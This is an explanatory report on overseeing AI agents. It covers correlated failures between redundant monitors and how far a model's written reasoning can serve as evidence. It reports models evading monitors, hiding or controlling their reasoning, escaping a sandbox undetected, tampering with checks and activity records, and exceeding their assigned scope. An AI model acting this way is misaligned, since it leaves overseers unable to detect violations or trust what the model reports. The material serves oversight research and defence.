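The one-out-of-two rule catches the most violations but nearly doubles the false alarms. The two-out-of-three rule catches more violations than a single monitor and raises fewer false alarms, so it is attractive where a needless shutdown would be very disruptive. Anthropic's automated check amounts to a two-out-of-two rule, because it blocks an action only when both of its stages flag it. Adding the second stage therefore cut false alarms but raised misses.

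A monitor that has failed silently always counts as a vote for "safe". Under a two-out-of-three rule, if one monitor has failed this way, the other two must both raise an alert, and the miss rate rises from 2.8% to 19%. Under the one-out-of-two rule, a failed monitor leaves the overseer with the working monitor's 10% miss rate. Because the company's monitor never raises false alarms, the one-out-of-two rule adds none, and it is clearly the better choice for this overseer.

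### The beta factor

A common-cause failure is one in which a single cause disables or misleads several instruments at once. Engineers estimate its effect with the beta factor, β, which is the share of each instrument's failures that it has in common with the others. For two monitors that each have a miss rate of m:

joint miss rate ≈ βm + ((1 − β)m)²

The first term counts misses with a shared cause, and the second counts separate misses that coincide by chance. With m at 10% and β at 10%, the terms are 1% and 0.81%, or 1.8% in total. With β at 50%, they are 5% and 0.25%, or 5.3% in total.

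| Share of misses in common (β) | Both monitors miss | Chance of a violation if both are silent |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 1.8% | 0.2% |
| 50% | 5.3% | 0.6% |
| 100% | 10% | 1.1% |

With β at 50%, a third monitor lowers the joint miss rate only from 5.3% to 5.0%, and adding more cannot bring it below 5% because all the monitors share those misses. Reducing β to 10% would lower the joint miss rate far more than adding monitors.

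The formula assumes that the monitors have equal miss rates, that a shared cause always defeats both, and that all other misses are independent. The last assumption can fail even if the monitors have no component in common, because some violations are harder to spot than others. Suppose half of all violations are blatant, and both monitors catch all of them. The other half are subtle, and each monitor independently misses 20% of them. Each monitor still misses 10% of violations overall, but both miss 4% of the subtle ones at once. That is 2% of all violations, twice the 1% expected if all their misses were independent.

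For industrial hardware, engineers following the IEC 61508 standard score factors such as physical separation and differences in design, then convert the score into a β. For sensors, β is between 1% and 10%. Those values are a poor guide to two language models that may have learned from much of the same text.

### Air France 447, 2009

Air France flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic on 1 June 2009, killing all 228 people aboard. The BEA, France's air accident investigation bureau, concluded in its 2012 final report that ice crystals had probably blocked the pitot probes, which measure airspeed. The aircraft had three probes so that its computers could reject a reading that differed from the other two, but all three were the same model and flew through the same ice.

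Surfing Complexity quotes a magazine account in which all three airspeed indications dropped to impossibly low values. The autopilot disengaged, and the flight controls switched to a mode without protection against stalling. Voting among the three probes could handle one bad probe, but a fourth probe of the same kind would probably have iced up too.

An alarm sounded when the autopilot disengaged, so the crew at least knew that something had failed. The BEA also described how the stall warning depended on the airspeed probes, a dependence that a list of the aircraft's sensors would not have shown. The warning relied on separate sensors that measured the angle of the wings to the airflow, but the computers treated those readings as invalid whenever measured airspeed fell below 60 knots. Once the aircraft was deep in a stall, its steep angle made the probes read that low, and the warning stopped.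 When a pilot lowered the nose, which was the right response, the speed reading recovered and the warning came back.

The two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019 had the opposite weakness. In each, software pushed the nose down because of a faulty reading from a single sensor of the same type. Bloomfield and Rushby cite the rule that no single fault may cause a catastrophic failure in a civil aircraft, and they call these crashes an egregious example of designers not dealing with such a fault. On the first aircraft, someone had miscalibrated the sensor during an earlier repair. Comparing it with a second sensor of the same type could have exposed the fault, because the second had not been through that repair. Identical instruments protect against a fault in one unit, but instruments that work differently are needed to protect against a condition that affects every unit.

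### How often language models make the same mistakes

Monitors from different AI companies may still make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions on a leaderboard run by HuggingFace, a company that hosts AI models. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On Helm, a Stanford leaderboard with 71 models, the figures were 60% and 33%.

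On HuggingFace's leaderboard, sharing a developer and sharing a base architecture each raised agreement by about 7 percentage points, so most of the agreement was present without either link. On Helm, a Google model and one from the company Writer agreed on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them. More accurate models also made mistakes that were more alike, even after allowing for developer and architecture.

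Kim and colleagues measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. These percentages are not values of β, because the overseer needs to know how often both monitors are wrong at once. A monitor either flags an action or does not, so two monitors that miss the same violation always give the same wrong answer.

A measure called error consistency comes closer. It compares how often two models are both right or both wrong with how often that would happen by chance:

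error consistency = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Two monitors that each miss 10% of violations would be expected to agree on 82% of them by chance. Error consistency across the violations is 0.09 if β is 10% and 0.47 if β is 50%, so an overseer with enough seeded violations can use it as a rough estimate of β.

In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) extended this measure to count different wrong answers as disagreement and to account for each model's confidence. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. The more accurate the models were, the more their mistakes overlapped. Harder questions increased the overlap only slightly, so Goel and colleagues do not think difficulty explains the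 trend.

If monitors follow the same pattern, upgrading both could leave the overseer worse off. When two monitors each miss 10% of violations and β is 10%, 1.8% of violations get past both. If the company replaces them with monitors that each miss 5%, but β rises to 50%, 2.6% get past both.

Polling many models may not help much either. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions, out of more than 12,000, that all 37 of its models got wrong, though some of those may be mistakes in the answer key rather than in the models' answers. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model scored 90.5%. The vote fell short even though at least one model had the correct answer to 98.4% of the questions.

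When only one model has the correct answer, a majority vote discards it, because nobody can tell in advance which model is right. An overseer of an agent can instead have a person check whenever any monitor raises an alert. Only one monitor then needs to detect the violation, though this rule produces more false alarms.

None of these studies measured how well models monitor agents. They had models choose among fixed answers, and the overlap could be larger or smaller when models search a long log for a leaked file. Still, the studies give an overseer reason to distrust a β of zero until someone has measured β on violations.

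### When the monitor resembles the agent

A monitor can also resemble the system it monitors. The AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes it as typical to use one frontier AI agent to monitor another. If both come from the same developer, the monitor may not recognize a mistake it would have made itself.

Goel and colleagues found a related bias in models that grade other models' answers without an answer key. As a judge, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from a much smaller Qwen model as correct, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On a multiple-choice version of the same questions, scored against known answers, the small Qwen model got 41% right and Llama got 51%. All nine judges in the study gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. Kim and colleagues explain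 how this can happen even when a judge doesn't favor models from its own developer. If the judge would give the same wrong answer as the model it is grading, it marks that answer as correct.

According to the Brazilian magazine Exame (2026), AISI has warned that models from one family may have similar blind spots. In a simulated security exercise, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra failed to flag 19% of the records in which GPT-6 Astra had committed a violation, and it did worse when it also received the agent's reasoning. The exercise doesn't show that the misses happened because the models are related, since that would take a comparison with an equally capable monitor from another developer. OpenAI had temporarily asked AISI to use only OpenAI's models to process the full reasoning text. AISI says the restriction made its evaluations less effective and harder to compare.

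### When varied evidence confirms less

The case for a second monitor that differs from the first is an instance of the variety-of-evidence thesis in philosophy of science, which holds that varied evidence confirms a hypothesis more strongly than the same amount of similar evidence. Bovens and Hartmann's model of unreliable instruments shows that the thesis is usually right but can fail.

They compare two good reports from one instrument with one good report from each of two independent instruments, all about the same test consequence. As before, r is the chance that an instrument is reliable, and a is the chance that an unreliable one gives a good report anyway. The two instruments confirm the hypothesis more if:

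r + a(1 − r) > ½

The left side is the chance that an instrument gives a good report when the consequence holds. The thesis fails when this chance is below one half, which happens when instruments are probably unreliable and unreliable instruments rarely give good reports.

For example, suppose r and a are both 20%, the hypothesis starts with a probability of 50%, and a reliable instrument always reports correctly whether the hypothesis is true. Two good reports from one instrument raise that probability to 88%, while one from each of two instruments raises it to 84%. An unreliable instrument would rarely give two good reports in a row, so getting two raises the chance that the instrument is reliable from 20% to 76%. With two instruments, each has only one good report to support its reliability.

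This exception does not apply to a monitor that fails by going silent, because a is then 1 and so is the left side of the inequality. Running the company's monitor again on the same log leaves the chance of a violation at 3.0%. Adding a second monitor that breaks down independently lowers it to 1.5%, even if the two miss exactly the same violations when working. If their misses are also independent, it drops to 0.9%.

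Claveau reached a similar result when he replaced Bovens and Hartmann's unreliable sources, which report at random, with systematically biased ones. In his model, the thesis holds when complete independence is compared with complete dependence, but between those extremes, a little more independence does not always bring more confirmation.

### Safety arguments with two lines of support

Developers sometimes defend a system with two separate arguments, such as a record of clean tests and a review of the design. Bev Littlewood and David Wright analysed this practice in *The Use of Multilegged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims for Software-Based Systems* (2007). In their model, the first argument comes from testing, which depends on an oracle that judges each result correctly. The second comes from verifying the software against its specification, which depends on the specification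 being right. In one plausible example, adding the second argument cut the remaining doubt to a third.

They also found cases where an entirely favourable second argument left an observer less confident than the first argument alone. This can happen when both arguments rely on the same assumption and the second result is so good that it casts doubt on that assumption.

Suppose the company checks an agent in two ways, both based on one list of forbidden actions. There is a 20% chance that the list is so incomplete that any agent would pass both checks. If the list is sound, the first check passes every safe agent and 10% of unsafe ones, while the second passes only 30% of safe agents and 5% of unsafe ones. If the prior probability that the agent is unsafe is 10%, passing the first check lowers it to 3.0%, but passing the second as well raises it to 4.9%. This is because few agents pass the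 second check when the list is sound, so a pass raises the probability that the list is that incomplete from about 22% to 48%.

If each check had its own list, and each list had an independent 20% chance of being defective, passing both checks would lower the probability to 1.7%. Littlewood and Wright do not say how often such reversals happen in practice. Before seeing any results, an overseer can at least ask the developer to estimate how often a safe system would pass the second check.

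### Looking for a single fault that silences both monitors

An overseer can judge whether two monitors are independent by listing what they share and checking each shared item for a fault that would keep both from raising an alert.

| What to compare | What the monitors might share | A fault that would silence both |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Similar text, or one model's outputs used to train the other | Neither learned to recognise a certain kind of violation |
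| Developer | A model family or a training method | Both accept the same misleading justification |
| Inputs | The agent's log or its own account of its work | The violation never enters the log |
| Infrastructure | A server, an alert channel or an access permission | The channel fails, or the agent disables it |
| Test cases | The same seeded violations | Both were tuned to catch familiar cases and miss a new one |

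Human reviewers also need to be checked for independence. Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* (2026) reports on an analysis by researchers at the University of Oxford and SaferAI, who warn that an agent submits its code with its own explanation and that reviewers tend to accept the stated intent. If a person and an AI monitor both start from that explanation, the same sentence could mislead them both. Agents also write some of the tests, so an agent's consistent blind spot can end up in the tests that should catch it.

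Bloomfield and Rushby note that critical industries require technical and organisational independence between the people who build a system and those who verify it, with stricter requirements for more dangerous systems. If the same team chose, tuned and tested both monitors, any mistake in its idea of what a violation looks like could affect both, even if the models came from different companies.

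The overseer can then measure the overlap. Suppose the company plants 200 violations and each monitor misses 20, including 10 that both miss. If the monitors were independent, we would expect both to miss only about 2. For the kinds of violation planted, this suggests a β of nearly 50%, although with so few joint misses the true joint miss rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 9%.

Shared faults can affect which second monitor is worth buying. Suppose the company's first monitor still has a 20% chance of silent failure, which leaves a 3.0% chance of a violation after a quiet week. One candidate for the second is another language model from the same family. It misses 10% of violations, has a β of 50% with the first, and sends its alerts through the same channel. If that channel causes the silent failures, silence from both monitors lowers the chance of a violation only to 2.6%.

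The other candidate is a simple rule that raises an alert when unusual amounts of data leave the company's network. It misses 30% of violations, including those that happen while it is out of order, but it runs on separate equipment and doesn't use the agent's log. If its misses are independent of the first monitor's, the chance of a violation falls to 0.9% when neither raises an alert. This cruder monitor is the better choice if it is really separate from the first. To check that, the company can switch off the first monitor's log and alert channel for an hour, stage a harmless fake leak, and see whether the network alert still reaches the overseer.

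## Using a model's written reasoning as evidence

On Friday evening the company's overseer can also read the agent's chain of thought, the text it wrote while working. If nothing in it looks suspicious, how much that is worth depends on what makes the text change. The operators at Three Mile Island needed to ask the same question about the valve lamp, which responded to the power supply rather than to the valve. An agent's reasoning text responds to what the agent is doing if the agent needs the text to do it. If the agent could write something else and still act the same way, innocent text is weak evidence of innocent conduct.

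### Why hard tasks may need written steps

Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) make the case for relying on a model's written reasoning in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, whose 41 authors include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and AISI. Their main argument starts from the Transformer, the design behind nearly all advanced language models. A Transformer produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It computes each token through a fixed stack of layers, and results move only upwards through the stack. To feed a result from a late layer into further steps, the model has to write something down and process it again from the bottom. Any chain of steps too long for the stack must therefore pass through the text, much as most people need paper to multiply two six-digit numbers.

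Korbak and colleagues distinguish a model's need to think aloud from its tendency to do so. Models often write out reasoning even when they don't need to, and some that cheated on a task first wrote phrases such as "Let's hack". Monitors can make use of this tendency, but training could remove it more easily than it could remove the need.

The way developers train reasoning models also helps make their written reasoning useful as evidence. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, and training strengthens whatever led to high scores. If the developer scores only the final result, training doesn't reward the model for making its reasoning look good. The reasoning can then contain things the model has learned to keep out of its answers, such as an intention to cheat.

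When a task requires written reasoning, some of the reasoning must appear in the text, but the incriminating part may not. People can usually follow the text because models learn from human language, but a model could in principle give words meanings that nobody else can decode. Some harmful acts also need hardly any reasoning. The company's agent could send out a confidential file with a single command, though it would probably need many written steps to work out how to get the file past the network's defences. Korbak and colleagues say that for acts that don't require written reasoning, monitoring the text can catch some misbehaviour but does not by itself provide strong evidence of safety.

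### Hints that models used but did not mention

In 2025 researchers at Anthropic tested whether models mention what has influenced them. They gave models questions with a hint pointing to one of the answers. When the hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether the model's written reasoning mentioned it. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek R1 did so in 39%. Newer models have replaced both, so the percentages are out of date, but researchers still use the test design.

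Given these percentages, an overseer learns much more from a mention of a hint than from its absence. Suppose the overseer thinks it equally likely that Claude 3.7 Sonnet did or did not use a hint, and that the model never mentions a hint it hasn't used. If the text mentions the hint, the overseer knows the model used it. If it doesn't, the likelihood ratio is only 1 divided by 0.75, or 1.3, and the chance that the model used the hint falls from 50% to 43%. For DeepSeek R1 it falls to 38%. The company's working monitor gives a likelihood ratio of 10.

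Zaman and Srivastava replied in 2026 that a hint can shape the written steps without appearing in them. Suppose a hint points to answer C, and the model writes an argument that emphasises the facts in favour of C but never mentions the hint. The argument may still be what leads the model to C. On this view, the text is incomplete but connected to the answer.

The reply is a good answer to the conclusion that such text is mere decoration, but it helps an overseer less, because the text may leave out the motive. The loan summaries that Smith, Chughtai and Nanda discuss have the same gap. Their critical wording could affect a decision about an applicant, but they never mention nationality. A monitor might still notice that an argument is one-sided, which gives it something to investigate.

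### How OpenAI measures monitorability

*Monitoring Monitorability*, by Guan, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI, defines monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict a specified property of an agent's actions, such as whether they will cause harm. The paper sets aside whether the text reflects everything a model computes. Text can leave out most of the computation and still be monitorable if it reveals the property. Even a complete account can be unmonitorable, for instance if it is in French and the monitor knows no French.

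To score a monitor, researchers need cases in which they already know the answer. Guan and colleagues obtain them in three ways:

- Intervention tests change one thing about a task and see whether the agent's behaviour changes. In one, the agent learns that nobody will deploy it if it shows advanced knowledge of cybersecurity. If its score drops, the monitor should find signs that it answered wrongly on purpose.
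- Process tests use problems with few possible solutions. If the only practical route runs through a particular theorem, a correct answer implies that the model used it, and the monitor should find the theorem in the text.
- Outcome-property tests use situations where the result reveals the conduct. If a coding task is impossible and the agent's code passes every check, the agent must have tampered with the checks.

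Intervention tests work only across many cases. When one agent gets one question wrong, nobody can tell whether it failed deliberately and hid it or didn't know the answer.

Guan and colleagues combine a monitor's two kinds of error into a single score:

monitorability score = (1 − miss rate) × (1 − false-alarm rate)

The company's monitor scores 0.9 × 1, or 0.9, while tossing a coin would score 0.25. Unlike plain accuracy, the score doesn't depend on how often agents misbehave. If 1% of runs contain a violation, a monitor that never flags anything is right 99% of the time, but it scores zero because it misses every violation.

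To judge how strongly a monitor's silence suggests that no violation occurred, an overseer should ask the developer for the miss rate and the false-alarm rate separately, because monitors with the same score can differ in this respect. A monitor that misses 10% of violations and wrongly flags 20% of harmless weeks scores 0.72, and so does one that misses 20% and wrongly flags 10%. Silence has a likelihood ratio of 8 for the first monitor but only 4.5 for the second.

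In these tests, a monitor that saw only the reasoning text did much better than one that saw only the agent's actions and final answers. A monitor that saw everything generally did best. Longer text was usually easier to monitor, and monitorability was quite low when agents wrote little. Guan and colleagues found that further reinforcement learning did not materially reduce monitorability in the models available at the time.

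### How far models can control their reasoning text

If a model can control how its written reasoning looks, innocent-looking reasoning may reflect only an instruction or incentive to look innocent. Researchers at OpenAI and several universities therefore measured controllability, which is how well a model can change features of its reasoning text on request. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* summarises their work from March 2026. The researchers took problems from existing benchmarks and added one instruction about the reasoning to each, such as to write only in lower case. They counted a success when the reasoning followed the instruction.

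OpenAI reports that 13 models, when instructed to control their written reasoning, succeeded in 0.1% to 15.4% of cases. Models often noticed in their reasoning that they were breaking the instruction, then kept breaking it. Telling a model that it was being monitored raised the success rate only slightly. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* adds that the same models could control their final answers in 37.8% to 69.3% of cases, so the difficulty was specific to the reasoning.

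OpenAI reports a maximum of 15.4%, but The Decoder gives 36.1% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Business Standard's *Future AI models may lie to appear safe in tests* lists among the 13 models. OpenAI describes its figure as covering current frontier models, which might exclude Claude 3.7 Sonnet because it was already a year old. Whichever maximum is correct, most models obeyed in fewer than one case in ten.

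OpenAI concluded that controllability was unlikely to pose a major risk to monitoring at the time, but it did not know why the scores were low or whether they would stay low. It promised to publish the score for each new frontier model as an early warning. Six months later, GPT-6 Astra's score was very different. The results below for the three newest models come from the controllability section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), as reported in Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’*. Those for the two older models come from The Decoder's account of an earlier system card.

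| Model | Reasoning that followed the instruction | Length of the reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 0.2% | 10,000 characters |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 0.3% | 10,000 characters |
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 1.7% | 750 to 1,250 tokens |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.1% | 750 to 1,250 tokens |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.9% | 750 to 1,250 tokens |

Control gets harder as the reasoning gets longer. Assuming about four characters a token, the two older models wrote roughly 2,500 tokens, so length may explain part of the gap between them and the others. The last three rows are a fair comparison, and they show control rising more than thirtyfold from GPT-5.5 Thinking to GPT-6 Astra.

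A model may be able to leave out a word on request without being able to hide a plan. According to the Russian magazine Инк, OpenAI found that in some tests, models with more control over their text were no better at getting past monitors. But OpenAI also found that GPT-6 Astra became harder to monitor when researchers told it to avoid detection. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi's commentary on the next release, quotes OpenAI as saying that GPT-6.2 Astra evades monitoring of its reasoning better than GPT-6 Astra in some tests.

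According to Infobae's *OpenAI admite que GPT-6 Astra reduce la capacidad humana para vigilar* (2026), OpenAI also found in one evaluation that merely telling GPT-6 Astra it was being monitored made its reasoning shorter. Financial Express reports that some successful simulated attacks contained no reasoning text, even at the highest reasoning settings. An overseer can at least see that the text is missing. If an agent with a large reasoning budget takes a drastic step without writing any reasoning, the overseer has lost a signal and should not treat its absence as reassuring.

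Lower monitorability also makes good results harder to interpret. Financial Express reports that in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra produced about half as many of the more serious misalignment flags as GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra may have misbehaved half as often, or the monitor may have missed more of its violations. For example, the flags would also halve if both models misbehaved equally often but the monitor caught 90% of Sol's violations and only 45% of Astra's. The overseer needs a miss rate for each model to tell these explanations apart.

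In its system card, quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, OpenAI describes the model's alignment as the main protection, meaning that the model doesn't try to misbehave in the first place. Monitoring adds visibility and a further layer of protection. OpenAI also writes in the same passage that reasoning text has been important for understanding how models are misaligned. If so, a drop in monitorability also weakens some of the evidence for alignment.

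### Problems solved without written reasoning

An overseer can rely on Korbak and colleagues' argument from necessity only for acts that are too hard for a model to carry out without writing. AISI has tracked where that limit lies. Its researchers Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues report in the abstract of *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, published on 2 December 2026, that many of the properties that make agents monitorable are weakening, some of them faster than AISI had expected.

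*AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, gives figures from the report. AISI measured the difficulty of mathematics problems by how long a strong competition student would need to solve them. GPT-6 Astra solved problems at the 40-minute level without writing out any working, while the best result from the models AISI had tested earlier was about 6 minutes. These times are estimates, and skill at mathematics may not carry over to planning a theft of data. Still, the jump makes it unsafe to assume that a plan must appear in a model's written reasoning just because a person would need half an hour to think it through.

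AISI's researchers also told models to leave specified content out of their reasoning. Recent models did this better than older ones, but still had great difficulty sustaining it over tens of thousands of words. This agrees with the March study, *Reasoning Models Struggle to Control Their Chains of Thought*, which found that control fell as models reasoned for longer. Control was also weaker on harder tasks and when a model needed the reasoning to get the right answer. AISI tested only models that it had explicitly instructed, and 凤凰网 notes that AISI gave no figures for how often models control their reasoning in ordinary use.

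Another AISI experiment suggests how well an overseer could monitor models without reading their reasoning. Researchers had models try to escape a simulated sandbox, a closed environment that limits what an agent can reach, while a monitor checked only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of Claude Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without setting off an alert, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The model refused to try in 64% of its runs, so undetected escapes made up about 16% of all runs. The version tested was a pre-release one with its safeguards switched off. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions.

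AISI thinks monitoring is still useful, especially when misbehaviour is hard to disguise or requires long reasoning. It sees no sign that the trends will reverse on their own.

### What is making the text less informative

In November 2026 OpenAI published *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki et al., 2026), which tracked two proxies for monitorability, how well models reason without writing and how well they control what they write. Models reasoned better without writing if their initial training had made them better at predicting text, and some changes to their architecture also improved this ability. Reinforcement learning and training on text produced by other models could both increase models' control over their written reasoning.

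Pachocki and colleagues call the two measures imperfect, but conclude that together they suggest models become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent. Better text prediction is one cause of this decline, but it is also a basic aim of training, so developers can't simply drop it as they could an unwise training method.

The finding about reinforcement learning seems to contradict the March study, where such training cut one model's controllability to less than a tenth. But that was a small open model trained on mathematics, so it is weak evidence about large models trained on many kinds of task. The effect probably depends on what the training rewards, and an overseer should not assume that more reinforcement learning either helps or harms monitoring.

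OpenAI has reported a decline, and according to 凤凰网, Google DeepMind has also acknowledged that its Gemini 4 Argon is less monitorable than earlier versions.

Saving money is another reason for developers to accept shorter text. Guan and colleagues found that a smaller model that reasons at length can often match a larger one that reasons briefly, and is easier to monitor. The smaller model needs more computing in total, and they call this extra computing a "monitorability tax". The company could use the smaller model only for agents with access to confidential data.

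### How training can make bad reasoning look innocent

Suppose a developer finds that a model sometimes writes about cheating in its reasoning, and starts to penalise such text during training. The model can avoid the penalty by not cheating or by cheating without writing about it, so training may strengthen either behaviour.

In the company's case, the agent might commit a violation in 100 of every 1,000 weeks and write about its intention in 80 of those 100. Its text would look innocent in the other 920 weeks, 20 of which would include a violation, so a week with innocent text would have a 2.2% chance of containing one. The developer might then penalise suspicious text until none is left.

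| After the training | Weeks with innocent text | Violations among them | Chance of a violation given innocent text |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent stopped committing the 80 violations it used to write about | 1,000 | 20 | 2% |
| The agent stopped writing about them | 1,000 | 100 | 10% |

The text looks innocent every week in both rows, so an overseer who sees only the text cannot tell which row describes the agent. In the lower row, the developer has in effect adjusted the text until it looked innocent, so it leaves the 10% prior unchanged.

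Guan and colleagues confirmed that rewarding models for the content of their reasoning can make them harder to monitor. They deliberately trained some models this way, and their tests detected the loss of monitorability. These were simple attempts, however, and the same tests might miss a subtler loss.

A model's written reasoning can also be shaped indirectly, even when nobody scores it. Korbak and colleagues point out that the same parts of a model often produce both its reasoning and its answers, so training the answers to look good may also change the reasoning. If users can read the reasoning, a developer may feel pushed to make it presentable. Even using the reasoning to find and repair faulty training tasks could, over many rounds of training, favour models whose cheating doesn't show in what they write. Korbak and colleagues do not rule out training the reasoning directly, since this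 might also make models reason more safely, but it makes the text less useful as evidence.

OpenAI disclosed that it had accidentally scored reasoning text while training several released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. It found no clear loss of monitorability but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* estimates that the evidence from OpenAI's investigation removed about 80% of the concern the incident would otherwise have added. This partial reassurance seems sensible, because the investigation could find large effects more easily than small ones. The incident also shows that a policy against scoring the text, such as OpenAI's, does not prove that no scoring took place. Outsiders would need the training records to know whether any had.

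### A monitor that did worse with the reasoning

Reasoning text can also make a monitor miss violations that it would otherwise catch. In the simulated security exercise that Exame reported, GPT-6.2 Astra reviewed records of GPT-6 Astra's violations and missed 19% of them without the full reasoning and 51% with it. If a monitor raised no false alarms and the prior chance of a violation in a given week were 10%, a week without alerts would leave a 2.1% chance of a violation at the lower miss rate and a 5.4% chance at the higher one.

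Exame's account does not give the number of records, which affects how likely it is that the difference arose by chance. With 20 records, the monitor would have missed about 4 without the reasoning and 10 with it. The true miss rates could then be from about 6% to 44% without the reasoning and from 27% to 73% with it, so the difference might be chance. With 200 records, the ranges would be about 14% to 25% and 44% to 58%, and the difference would be very unlikely to be chance. If the monitor judged the same records both times, the number of verdicts that changed would be even more informative.

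If the effect is real, it most likely occurred because the monitor accepted a plausible justification in the agent's text. Anthropic withholds its agent's explanations from its automated check to avoid this problem. *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (Brodsky, 2026) reports on research suggesting that monitoring can fail when the reasoning is the main clue that something has gone wrong. The two models are also related, which may have contributed to the effect because related models can share blind spots.

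Guan and colleagues found the opposite, that monitors generally did best when they saw everything. But they tested models from 2025, which had much less control over their text than GPT-6 Astra. Both results could be right, in which case an overseer would have to measure the effect again for each new pairing of agent and monitor.

Reasoning text has been most clearly useful to people who already knew something had gone wrong. In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. According to Infobae, Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, who led an outside investigation, said it would have been much harder without transcripts of the agents' reasoning. When AISI's staff found GPT-6 Astra attacking simulated targets outside its assignment, they also saw from its reasoning that it had often recognised the limits and gone past them. Neither group relied on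 innocent-looking reasoning to show that nothing had happened.

To benefit from the model's reasoning without letting it prevent an alert, the company can run its monitor twice, once on the actions alone and once on the actions with the reasoning, and investigate if either run raises an alert. At the miss rates from the simulated exercise, the two runs together would miss at most 19% of violations, and fewer if the reasoning exposed some that the actions did not. This requires a second run and may cause more false alarms.

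### When the text deserves weight

An overseer can give substantial weight to reasoning that looks innocent when the reasoning is long, the model could not have done the task well without it, nobody has trained the model to make it look innocent, and it matches what the model did. These conditions support one another. For example, long text is harder for a model to control, but length doesn't help if the model adds pages of text it doesn't use.

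| Condition | How to check it | Who can usually check |
|---|---|---|
| The reasoning is long | Count the tokens before each important action | The overseer |
| The agent needs it | Shorten or alter the text and see whether the result gets worse | The developer, or an overseer who can rerun the task |
| Nobody trained it to look innocent | Examine what the developer scored during training | The developer |
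| It agrees with the actions | Compare the steps in the text with server and network records | The overseer |

Korbak and colleagues suggest testing whether a model needs its written reasoning to reach its answer. If changing the reasoning rarely changes the answer, the text may accompany the real computation without being part of it. This test is the nearest thing to inspecting the connection between the reasoning and the answer directly, but its result applies only to the kind of task tested.

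Agreement with actions is the only one of these checks that uses evidence from outside the model. Suppose the company's agent writes that it is compressing old files to free up space. The server records should then show smaller files, and the network records should show no large transfer. If both match, the overseer has evidence that the text alone could not provide. A mismatch is a reason to investigate, even if the written explanation is convincing. 凤凰网 reports that when OpenAI's agents tried to alter records of their own activity, they still disclosed this openly in their reasoning, and that METR found no evidence that they had managed to tamper with the reasoning.

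The overseer can also ask the model follow-up questions. In preliminary tests, Guan and colleagues found that doing this, and giving the monitor the reasoning behind the model's replies, made many kinds of behaviour easier to detect. Those replies need the same checks as the original text.

For the company's week, how much innocent-looking text lowers the chance of a violation depends on how often the text would look innocent after a violation that the working monitor missed. If that would happen 80% of the time, innocent text lowers the chance only from 1.1% to 0.9%. If it would happen 30% of the time, the chance falls to 0.3%. The company can estimate this share by planting violations and checking how often the text looks innocent for those the monitor misses. It should make separate estimates for tasks like a quick file transfer and a week-long database migration, because an agent may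 need pages of reasoning for the migration and none for the transfer.

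## Test results and sensor readings that the monitored system can influence

Industrial instruments fail because of wear, bad wiring or ice, none of which depends on what the operators are trying to find out. The relief valve at Three Mile Island, for example, would have stuck open whether or not anyone was looking at its indicator lamp. An engineer can therefore test a valve and expect it to work the same way the next day. An overseer cannot assume this about an AI agent, which may behave differently when it suspects that someone is checking. The agent can also shape its own reasoning text, and it may be able to change other records that the monitor processes.

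### A diamond that only looks safe

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI alignment, studies the problem through a thought experiment. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* describes a diamond in a vault, a set of cameras, and a model that predicts very accurately what the cameras will show over the next hour. The model may predict images of a safe diamond because the diamond will stay in the vault, or because someone will tamper with the cameras or replace the diamond with a fake.

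The model has to keep track of what happens in the vault, including any tampering, to predict the footage well, so the information the owner wants is probably somewhere inside the model. Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) means getting a model to report such information when nobody can check the report.

An obvious approach is to train the model to answer "Is the diamond still there?" on examples that people have already judged. The model can get all of those examples right either by reporting what it has inferred about the diamond or by predicting what a person would conclude from the footage. ARC calls a model that does the latter a human simulator.

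| What happened | What the cameras show | Answer from the model's own knowledge | Answer from a human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stayed in the vault | A diamond | Safe | Safe |
| A robber took it in plain view | An empty vault | Gone | Gone |
| A robber took it and tampered with the cameras | A diamond | Gone | Safe |

The answers differ only in the last row. People who judge that case from the footage will label it "safe", so training on their labels would penalise the honest answer. Leaving out every case where tampering is possible doesn't solve the problem, because the remaining examples fit both ways of answering equally well.

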